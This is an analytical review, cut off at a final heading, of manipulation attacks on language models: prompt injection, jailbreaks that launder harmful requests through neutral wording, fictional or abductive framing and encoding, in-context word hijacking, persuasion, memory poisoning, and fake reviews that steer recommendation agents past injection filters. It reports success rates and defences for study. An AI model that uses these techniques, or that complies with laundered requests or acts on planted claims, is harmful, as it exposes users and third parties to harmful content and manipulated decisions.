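# Content laundering and instruction following in manipulation attacks on language models

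## The parts of a manipulation attack

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants, search assistants and coding tools all work by repeating that step. A manipulation attack uses the text a model reads to make it give an answer or take an action that its developer or user does not want. Often the attacker only needs to be able to write something the model will read. Attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it calls tools and takes actions for a user. An agent that reads a doctored web page can then place an order or send a file.

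The parts of a manipulation attack can be varied separately. Its content may be a command to do something or a claim that something is true. Either may come with a rationale, a stated reason that makes the action or claim look justified. The text reaches the model through a channel, which may be a user message, a web page, a tool result, stored memory or training data. The last part is the step at which the model accepts or rejects the text, which determines whether the attack succeeds.

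### One sequence of text

Before a model answers, the software around it assembles everything relevant into one sequence. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent has done and fetched so far. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step t as

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where s is the system prompt, u the user's task, each a an action of the agent, and each o the observation that the action brought back, such as an email or a web page. The notation keeps these apart. The model receives them as a single string of tokens, the word fragments it computes with, and special marker tokens around each part name its role: system, user, assistant, tool. An attacker who controls one observation has put words into every later context too.

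Developers rank these roles by authority. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) condensed several vendors' published rules into a single ranking, with the system prompt near the top, the user's message in the middle, and web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs at the bottom, where text has no authority. A model learns to respect this ranking in training, but nothing in its architecture enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to keep a command separate from the value a visitor typed, so that the database engine cannot execute the value, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, and role markers are just more tokens.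 David C therefore doubts that anyone will prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weakly role markers determine the role a model assigns to text. They trained a simple classifier to read the role assigned to each token from the model's internal activations. The training data was identical web text inside different role markers, so the classifier could learn only from the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. With all markers removed, it scored 83%. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers, it scored 85% again, so the wording had more effect than the markers.

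The same paper also has behavioural evidence, which is needed because a classifier's reading does not measure behaviour and the gardening case is only one transcript. Ye and colleagues forged passages of reasoning that justified harmful requests, and the attack succeeded in 61% of cases. When a second model reworded the forgeries to remove the target model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

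Labels make a model more likely to read a text correctly, but they don't guarantee it as a program's syntax does. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) describes tests in which a user pastes a text and then types a comment about it. Without a marked boundary, every model worked some of the comment into the edited text, and a blank line did not help significantly. Explicit boundary markers significantly reduced the error in 19 of 20 models but did not eliminate it.

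### Jailbreaks, injections and poisoning

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a message to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. The harm falls mostly on other people. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as social engineering, like a phishing email. If the planted text is a command and the agent obeys it, the attack is an instruction injection. In poisoning, an attacker plants text in training data or in a collection that a model searches, perhaps long before anyone asks the question the attacker is targeting. The harm falls on whoever asks it.

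These differences matter for defense. As He and colleagues point out, a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse. An agent that stops work when it detects an injection blocks the attack but fails its user, who still needs the rest of the email.

The classes overlap. A review planted in a searchable collection is both poisoning of the collection and an indirect injection against the agent that retrieves it. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding instructions from an application or a user. Under these definitions, talking a translation tool into writing code is an injection but not a jailbreak. Their definition of injection also assumes that the planted text contains an instruction, so it leaves out attacks that consist only of claims. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) instead bases the distinction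 on a source's authority, meaning the right, granted by the user or the system, to settle a particular decision.

### Three mistakes and one supplier

Planted text works only if the model makes a mistake. The model may treat data as a command and carry out an instruction it should only have read. It may mistake untrusted text, such as a stranger's message, for a trusted record, such as a company file. Or it may believe a false claim even though it has correctly identified where the claim came from. "Believe" here means only that the model's answer or action treats the claim as true.

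In a hypothetical case, a factory's buyer asks an assistant to choose between two pressure valve suppliers, Aldmoor and Corvane, and to take the cheaper one with a valid safety certificate. The assistant can read the factory's own supplier register and a public trade forum. Both suppliers have valid certificates and Aldmoor is cheaper, so Aldmoor should get the order. An attacker who wants Corvane to get it can post one message on the forum.

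| Version | What the attacker posts | Mistake the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | An order to any assistant reading the page to choose Corvane | Taking data for a command |
| Command dressed as routine business | A purchasing notice that sends this quarter's valve orders to Corvane and asks the reader to log them as usual | Taking data for a command, perhaps because the model also takes a forum post for a company record |
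| Bare false claim | A statement that Aldmoor's certificate has lapsed | Believing a false claim |
| False claim with a rationale | The same statement, with the explanation that Aldmoor moved its plant and missed the re-inspection | Believing a false claim that now comes with a reason |

Both commands are for the same action, and both claims contain the same falsehood. The claims never mention Corvane and contain no instructions. The attacker uses them only to supply a false input to the buyer's own rule, which requires a valid certificate. An assistant could refuse every order it found on a web page, never confuse the forum with the register, and still drop Aldmoor because it believed the certificate had lapsed.

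An assistant can be wrong about where a text came from or about whether it is true, and the two mistakes are easy to confuse. When the assistant believes the attacker's claim on the forum, it is wrong about whether the claim is true. It would be wrong about the source if the attacker had forged the claim as an entry in the supplier register. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents' stored memories, separates the two questions by design. It gives each memory a trust label based only on the channel it arrived through, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. The label is easy to assign because nobody has to establish the truth first, but it is an incomplete defense because the assistant must still decide how far to believe a correctly labelled forum post.

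### Where "laundering" comes from

Propaganda researchers used the term "laundering" before it appeared in work on language models. In his 2012 theory of information laundering, Adam Klein compared the spread of extreme ideas to criminals passing illegal funds through banks. The ideas move through blogs, social networks and search engines until little trace of their origin remains. Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, traced 32 cases and divided the process into the phases of money laundering. In placement, someone distorts an original piece of information. In layering, intermediaries distort it further and spread it. In integration, legitimate outlets or social media users accept the result. Wilbur (2026), in *Blurring the Source*, calls the gradual loss of source cues through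 repetition and borrowing "attribution decay".

Several recent papers on agents still use the term in this sense. They deal with provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and what has happened to it since.

- In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rewrites outside content into a form with higher authority as it stores it in memory.
- *Compaction Laundering* (2026) concerns the summaries that coding agents make of their own long sessions, which flatten the text so that its origins disappear. Every long session requires such a summary, so an agent without any memory feature is exposed too.
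- *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "safety attribute laundering" for the next stage, when text that has lost its provenance appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants.
- *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) counts three routes: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that echoes the attacker's text, and corroboration that the attacker manufactures by repetition.

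*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses "laundering" in a different sense. The attacker alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model honestly describes the wrong thing. The falsehood then reaches the user with the model's credibility behind it.

Content laundering means rewriting a harmful request or a false claim so that it reads as benign while its effect stays the same. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) comes closest to this sense. It removes the words that trigger refusals from a harmful request but keeps the request's intent and details. Turning the plain order for Corvane into a purchasing notice is content laundering, and so is giving the lie about Aldmoor a respectable explanation. If a summary omits that the lie came from a forum, that is loss of provenance, a separate problem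 that may need a different remedy.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. In the valve example, it would be the share of runs in which the assistant picks Corvane. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar experiments with planted reviews and counts the queries in which an agent names the attacker's listing as its primary or only recommendation.

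It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded, and the measured success rate depends heavily on how answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack scored 96.0% under a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. Vicuna, one of the three models, had only translated the request back into English in 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed.

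An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of tries therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

The measured success rate also depends on which step of the attack is counted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports one configuration in which the immediate attack success rate was 0.083, while the rate of laundering into memory was 0.990. The agent rarely misbehaved right away, but it almost always stored the outside text in a form that carried more authority than the original.

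In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that rates are comparable when the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the rates validly measure them. They give a medical example in which two-year survival under a new treatment should not be compared with three-year survival under the old one. A valid comparison is enough to rank two attacks, but explaining the ranking requires that the attacks differ in only one respect. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests led one that wraps them in nested fiction by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed both the number of responses allowed and the number of parallel searches. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the response limit.

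The supplier example has the same problem. The false claim with a rationale drops the plain command's instruction and Corvane's name, and adds a safety problem and a reason. If the success rate rises, any of these changes could be responsible. The false claims with and without a rationale differ almost only in the reason. The reason also makes the post longer, so a careful experimenter would pad the bare claim with something irrelevant.

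Zendel and colleagues hold the number and position of the planted reviews fixed and change what the reviews assert. They also run the task with nothing planted, and in those runs the agents chose the attacker's listing on 0.7% of queries. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) recommends running every benchmark item without the attack, because a measure that registers success with no attack present is measuring something else. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) studies the channel instead of the content by keeping the text identical to the byte and changing only the role marker around it.

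### Content or channel

A defense can judge the content of a text or restrict what the text's channel can influence. A filter that detects commands should catch the plain command on the trade forum but may miss the purchasing notice. It would not catch the two claims, because they contain no commands and an honest customer could have posted either of them word for word. A rule that only the supplier register can settle whether a certificate is valid, and only the buyer can direct an order, would stop all four versions without anyone reading them closely. But it would also make the assistant ignore a correct forum post if Aldmoor's certificate had lapsed and the register was out of date.

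## How jailbreaks rewrite harmful requests as benign ones

A rule about which sources may settle which decisions would protect the valve order, but it does little against a jailbreak. The user of a chat assistant has the right to give it instructions, so a defense based on distrusting the channel would mean distrusting every user. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested is an exception, because it passes off the user's text as the model's own. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the model recognises from the content that the request is harmful. This makes jailbreaks a fairly clean test of content laundering, because an experimenter can keep the channel and the harmful goal fixed and change only how the request reads.

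### Requests without the warning words

Researchers usually measure refusals with public collections of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers would rarely write such requests, because they are full of "triggering cues". Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad in any context, while others, such as "without getting caught", are made of neutral words that sound bad only in a harmful request. The AdvBench requests also include many near-duplicates, so a model that refuses one request gets credit for refusing many similar ones. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of maths problems.

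Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests with two operations to find out how much the cues matter. The first replaces loaded words with neutral, positive or descriptive ones. The second moves the request out of the real world, for instance into a game, and replaces real people and institutions with fictional ones. They wrote a few rewrites by hand and gave them to GPT-5.1 as examples for producing the rest.

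An answer about an imaginary city may be useless in a real one, so a judge model, again GPT-5.1, rated each answer on two five-point scales, one for safety and one for practicality. The safety scale measures how much harm the answer exposes relative to the original request, so an answer counts as safe if the rewrite lost the original intent. The practicality scale measures whether the details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. The attack succeeds only if the answer is rated in the worst three grades for safety and the best three for practicality. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge's ratings matched the majority of three human experts in 90% of cases on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with each other in 82% and 77% of cases, respectively.

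The table gives attack success rates in percent for the original requests and after a single rewrite.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 91.8 | 14.0 | 80.5 |
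| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 92.3 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 4.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 83.0 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 79.1 |

A model's score on the original requests is a poor guide to its score on the rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench requests but had the highest attack success rate of any model on the rewritten ones. The method also worked on StrongREJECT, a collection not used to design it, where the mean success rate rose from 3.5% to 88.1%. When Golchin and Wetter let the rewriting model try again with its failed attempts as feedback, the success rate against every model reached between 90% and 100% within a few rounds, although some of that gain comes from having more tries.

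Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues cause most refusals. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they neutralized the wording and made the setting fictional at the same time. Moving a request into a game removes some loaded words, but it also gives the model an innocent reason to answer, since people do design games. Separating the two effects would require testing neutral wording in a real setting and loaded wording in a fictional one.

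### Explanations in place of procedures

The attack in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) presents the harmful act as something a person has already done and asks the model to work out how that person probably did it. Joo and colleagues call this abductive framing, after the philosopher C. S. Peirce's theory of abduction, or inference to a plausible explanation. The prompt asks for an explanation, but a good explanation contains the same steps as a set of instructions. The attack also encodes the sensitive words, for example as numeric character codes. The model refuses if there is too little encoding and cannot work out the request if there is too much, so Joo and colleagues set the amount for each model.

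The attack made one attempt at each AdvBench request, and only answers with the highest harm score counted as successes. It succeeded on 98.8% of requests with GPT-4o, 98.7% with Qwen2.5 7B, 72.9% with Llama 3 8B and 70.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also tested the framing and the encoding separately. The framing made a difference on every model, most of all on Qwen2.5 7B. Encoding was crucial for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, the two most resistant models, but added little on GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5 7B. The style of encoding also mattered for Claude: the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time with plain character codes and 70.6% with the codes in reverse order. Encoding hides a word by making it hard to read, but it doesn't make the word seem benign, so only the framing launders content.

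Joo and colleagues also ran the reverse of Golchin and Wetter's experiment. They took harmful requests containing words such as "suicide" or "bomb" and rewrote them to have an educational purpose, keeping those words. The models still refused some of the rewritten requests. When the original request had no such words, the models accepted nearly every harmless version. Models also often answer harmful requests that lack the usual words, and both results suggest that refusal depends heavily on vocabulary.

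Joo and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to refuse their attack. The training examples used character codes, and the tests also included other encodings. After one pass through the training data, the attack's success rate had fallen from 75.8% to 13.4% with character codes, but only from 68.6% to 55.8% with an unfamiliar emoji encoding. The model's acceptance of benign requests with similar keywords had also dropped, from 93.4% to 69.2%. After two passes almost no attack worked, but the model accepted only 1.7% of the benign requests, and after three passes 1.3%.

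The experiment by Joo and colleagues does not establish their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable. The training they describe pairs attack prompts with refusals and includes no similar requests that the model should answer. Their sample benign request also opens with the same kind of third-person statement as the attack, so the model may have learned to refuse requests worded that way. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *HARC*, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture raised wrongful refusals on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, from 10.9% to 23.9%. Their own method lowered them to 3.5% and made the model refuse more jailbreaks. However, they did not use the attack by Joo and colleagues, and an attack that hides requests in program code still succeeded 29% of the time.

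### Harm and refusal as separate signals

When a laundered request gets through, the model may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. Researchers try to tell these apart by looking at activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activations h for each group, and subtract:

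v = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts)

Scaling the result to length one gives a direction. The more a new prompt's activations point along it, the more the prompt resembles the harmful group. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to find a direction that controls refusal. Removing it from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

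Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. Other researchers had often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness. The paper compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the closing markers after the instruction. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

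Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by following harmless instructions with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reply was a concession that the refusal direction may only bring out the words models use to refuse. This is a bigger problem for the name "refusal direction" than for the finding, because adding the direction still generally left the model's judgment of harm unchanged.

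Jailbreaks seem to exploit both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the attacks that lowered it most, which used distractors and poems, did not have the highest success rates, so a weaker harmfulness signal cannot fully explain why jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

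Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed its refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Hiding the request in program code suppressed both. PAIR is the closest of the three to content laundering, and under it the model fails to recognize the request as harmful. Oddly, the model did not refuse even though its refusal signal was active. The readings come from a late layer, where the two signals are most distinct, and earlier layers may already have determined that the model would comply.

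The harmfulness signal often returns once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response and found strong harmfulness and refusal signals for the persona attack and PAIR, and weaker ones for the code attack. By then the model had already begun to comply, and it continued. This is a reason to check the answer as well as the request, as some classifiers do by reading them together.

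Chua and colleagues used this finding to design their training method, which ties the two signals together. For a harmful prompt, part of the quantity that training minimises is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with each direction and m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach m. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and for harmless prompts the training pushes both signals down. On Llama 3.1 8B this cut PAIR's success from 47% to 6%, but the code attack's only from 35% to 29%. The training strengthens signals that are already there, and the code attack leaves almost none. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the method and design around it.

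### Harmless words with a harmful meaning

A request can also become harmful after the model has started to process it. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid et al., 2025) describes an attack that replaces a harmful word with an everyday one in a series of sentences, then uses the everyday word in the request. The request is harmless or silly on its own, but the model gets the word's new meaning from the preceding sentences, much as a reader picks up slang from context.

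Yona and colleagues tracked how the word's meaning changed across the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. They copied the word's activation from each layer into a second, neutral prompt and had the model put it into words. Activations from early layers produced the everyday word, and those from later layers increasingly produced the harmful one. The refusal direction has most effect at layer 12, before this change. Yona and colleagues compare this to a software bug in which a value changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. But they averaged over 29 requests on which the attack had worked, so the result doesn't show whether the timing differs when the attack fails.

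Another explanation they offer is that the word carries both meanings at once, with enough of the harmful one to produce a harmful answer but too little to trigger a refusal. In Gemma 3 27B, one context sentence was often enough to get a harmful answer, and adding more sentences led to more refusals. This is consistent with a mixture of meanings in which added sentences strengthen the harmful one until it triggers a refusal. It would also fit the timing explanation if the extra sentences make the harmful meaning appear at an earlier layer.

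The scores in this study are averages of answer quality, with zero for a refusal, so they are not comparable with the success rates above. With one context sentence, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 75%, against 28% for the plain request. With 50 context sentences, GPT-4o scored 31%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16% and o1 15%. Yona and colleagues may have given these three models too many sentences, since larger models refused more as the context grew. The smallest Gemma models missed the new meaning and answered about the literal word, a failure that did not come from safety training.

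### Persuasion since 2024

Other jailbreaks leave the harmful request recognisable and add a rationale. PAP, a well-known 2024 example by Zeng and colleagues, rephrases requests persuasively. When Chua and colleagues reran it in 2026 on two small open models from 2024, its success rates were 65.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. Their training method reduced these rates to 1% and 4%.

Persuasive prompts seem to affect a model's decision to refuse more than its recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal inside Qwen2 and tested it on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model. The detector identified 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, identified 17.8%. So in most of these cases, Qwen2 had the information it needed to refuse.

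Newer versions spread the persuasion over a conversation. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among 18 kinds of social influence, such as authority, urgency and the promise of a benefit, over up to four turns. It succeeded on all 80 HarmBench requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, on 58.8% against GPT-5.1 and on 42.5% against GPT-OSS-120B. The system can try up to 24 strategies per request and stops when one works, so these figures are well above the chance that a single conversation succeeds.

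*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.6% on DeepSeek R1, Qwen2.5-Max and o4-mini. Its prompts invoke an authority and supply excuses that shift responsibility away from the model. The paper counts an attack as successful if it puts harmful content into the model's visible reasoning without changing the final answer to an ordinary question. This differs from getting a model to answer a harmful request, and neither success rate is a good guide to the other.

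### The instruction that remains

A laundered request is still a command, and the model has learned to carry out users' commands, so laundering may not be the only reason these attacks work. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests still tell the model to produce something. Joo and colleagues turn the harmful sentence into a statement about the past, but then ask for the steps and tell the model how to begin its reply. They say this last part exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. Their separate tests of framing and encoding don't measure how much the instruction adds, because both still give the model a request to carry out.

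Chen and colleagues came closest to a test when they removed one family of influences at a time and reran their attack on GLM-4.7.

| What the attack may use | Success rate | Requests out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75.0% | 60 |
| No concrete task framing | 56.2% | 45 |
| No promise of a benefit | 57.5% | 46 |
| No pressure | 71.2% | 57 |
| No appeals to the relationship | 71.2% | 57 |
| No appeals to legitimacy | 77.5% | 62 |

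Appeals to legitimacy are the part most like a rationale, since they make the request look proper. Removing them made no real difference. Successes rose by two out of 80 requests, or 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about five points for a rate near 75%. Removing the framing that makes a request concrete and doable reduced successes by 15. In conversations where the three most resistant models had refused firmly, Chen and colleagues found that switching to concrete task framing was the only change that tended to make the next answer better for the attacker on all three.

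The removal experiment covers only one model, and the search can compensate for a missing family by using the others more, so the drops may understate each family's effect. Legitimacy may matter more on other models. On GPT-OSS-120B, conversations that used it early had a success rate 23 points higher, although this is only a correlation. Chen and colleagues describe their findings as behavioural and not causal. An attack without concrete task framing also still contains a request, though a vaguer one.

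Still, the result counts against the idea that jailbreaks only launder content. Laundering can remove the model's grounds for refusing, but on GLM-4.7 the clarity of the attacker's instructions also mattered a great deal. Jailbreak experiments cannot easily remove the instruction, because if the user asks for nothing, there is no particular answer to expect. Measuring the effect of a false reason alone requires a setup in which someone else gives the model a task and the attacker supplies only a claim relevant to it.

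## How a plausible false reason steers a model without a command

Recommendation assistants provide such a setup. The user sets the task, the agent reads reviews by strangers, and the attacker can only add false reviews to the page. A false review changes the outcome if the agent treats it as evidence when pursuing the user's goal, as with the lie about Aldmoor's certificate.

A model can read a claim without accepting it. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), simulated actors received the same false testimony under three arrangements for trusting its source. The declared level of trust determined whether they added the false claim to their working beliefs. Actors that accepted it acted on it between 838 and 993 times per run. An agent reading a review page usually has no such trust setting, so whether it accepts a claim depends more on the content of the reviews.

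### An invented hazard

Zendel and colleagues tested six models on ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers, cooking classes and wineries. Each service had 50 questions from travellers and one page of reviews and listings, a few thousand tokens long. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend LocalGems, a fictional company. The attacker knew the type of service and could post reviews, but had no access to the model, its instructions or its search system.

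Every attack review had the same four parts. The writer described a trip, made a claim about the providers, presented LocalGems as better for a reason tied to that claim, and recommended it. Only the claim varied. It described an invented safety hazard at the competing providers, cited an invented official endorsement of LocalGems, or compared LocalGems with its rivals on qualities such as price and expertise.

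For comparison, Zendel and colleagues put the same number of other texts in the same positions. An attack succeeded if the agent named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation.

| What the attacker planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Commands to the model | 66.0% |
| Reviews inventing a safety hazard | 60.4% |
| Reviews inventing unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Praise for LocalGems with no complaint | 6.8% |
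| Nothing | 0.7% |

The commands and the misconduct complaint ran on four of the six models, and the praise and the clean page on three, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, the hazard did better than the misconduct complaint in all ten services and on all four models, by between 22.8 and 84.4 percentage points. A statistical test found no significant difference between the misconduct complaint and praise. An accusation is therefore not enough, and Zendel and colleagues conclude that the safety framing drives the choice. They call the effect "voluntary servitude" because the agent serves the attacker by following its own judgment about safety.

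### Ruling out the competition

An agent can recommend LocalGems by disqualifying other providers or by keeping them all and ranking LocalGems first. A judge model labelled which of these happened in each answer where the attack succeeded. When the reviews invented a hazard, the agent disqualified a legitimate provider in 97–99% of successful attacks on four models and in 70–75% on the other two. The share was at most 64% for false endorsements and at most 28% for comparisons. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Flash identified a provider's older, genuine reviews as overwhelmingly positive but treated the recent false ones as a sign that the provider had become unsafe.

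These labels are less reliable than the success rates. A person relabelled 100 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on success in 90% of cases. Agreement on the route the agent took was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.479 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The reasons a model gives may also differ from what caused its choice. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had changed an answer for the worse sometimes justified the change by citing other people or a consensus, although the prompt had mentioned neither.

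When an agent decides also depends on its settings. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how far an agent's compliance with planted commands was already settled once it had read them. The measure fell from 0.91 to 0.62 when the agent reasoned before acting. If claims work the same way, which the experiment did not test, reasoning gives an agent more opportunity both to reject a planted claim and to persuade itself to accept one.

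Hazards were not the most effective claims on every model. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the three kinds of review.

| Model | Hazard | Comparison | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 73.5 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7 | 87.9 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9 | 85.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7 | 73.6 | 68.1 |
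| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 |

Reviews that compared LocalGems with its competitors scored above 73% on five models, while simple praise scored 6.8%. Comparisons were the most effective approach on four models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, was most vulnerable to invented hazards. Safety framing may explain why an invented hazard works better than an invented ethical lapse, but an attacker does not need it on most models. Perhaps the attack must give the agent a reason to prefer one provider to another, and a hazard is one of several such reasons. Zendel and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B also have identical scores in two columns, which is odd for models of such different sizes.

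### Advice to human readers

None of the reviews address the model, but they do more than make claims. The sample hazard review, for example, ends by telling readers to choose LocalGems. An agent could be following that advice even though it was written for people, which would make the attack closer to instruction injection than it first appears.

The misconduct complaint has the same structure, including the recommendation, but it succeeded only 8.2% of the time, so the recommendation cannot produce the effect alone. It may still be necessary, because an agent that rejects one tour company has to pick another, and the review names one. In a later test on three services, Claude Haiku 4.5 disqualified a legitimate provider in 90.0% of its answers but recommended LocalGems in only 52.7%, so disqualifying a competitor was not always enough to get LocalGems recommended. Testing the hazard without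 the recommendation would show how much the recommendation contributes. The valve attack would not need a recommendation, since Corvane is the only other supplier.

The attacker also wrote a quarter of the reviews in the main experiment, which is a lot for a busy page. To test whether fewer would work, Zendel and colleagues expanded the page for jeep tours to 120 reviews. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with four false reviews and 78% with 32. These figures are averages across two models with 25 questions each, and the models' results differed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose LocalGems at least 92% of the time with every number of false reviews tested. Grok 4.3 chose it 52% of the time with four, 40% with 16 and 64% with 32. A few false reviews can evidently be enough, but the test is too small to show how success changes with their number.

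Moving the hazard reviews from the top of the page to the middle had a modest effect. The largest drop in their success rate among the three models tested was on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 22.8% to 13.0%. Fake upvotes changed their success rate by at most 3.4 points.

### Success behind a filter

Many services screen incoming text with a detector trained to recognise injected commands. Zendel and colleagues estimated an attack's success behind such a filter by multiplying two rates:

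success behind the filter = success without a filter × share of planted items that pass

For Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, the results were

hazard reviews: 60.4% × 0.78 = 47.1%
commands: 66.0% × 0.16 = 10.6%

The hazard reviews were therefore about 4.4 times as effective as the commands. A second detector, from ProtectAI, passed every hazard review and 54% of the commands, so the rates were 60.4% and 35.7%, a ratio of 1.7. Lakera Guard also blocked 8% of genuine reviews, so part of its success against the hazard reviews may come from a general tendency to flag reviews.

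The detector screens each review separately, and a page contains several planted ones, but the multiplication treats each attack as a single item that passes or fails. If four commands each had an independent 16% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. If one item that got through worked as well as the whole set, commands would succeed about 33% of the time behind Lakera Guard and hazard reviews about 60%, a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 4.4. Similar texts tend to pass or fail together, so the true ratio is probably between these two.

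The choice of commands matters too. Zendel and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2024 paper, and a command disguised as routine business might pass a filter more often. Claims may have an advantage even without a filter. Zendel and colleagues cite *SIREN*, a 2026 study in which claims worked better than commands when the retrieved sources stayed the same.

### Browsers and search systems

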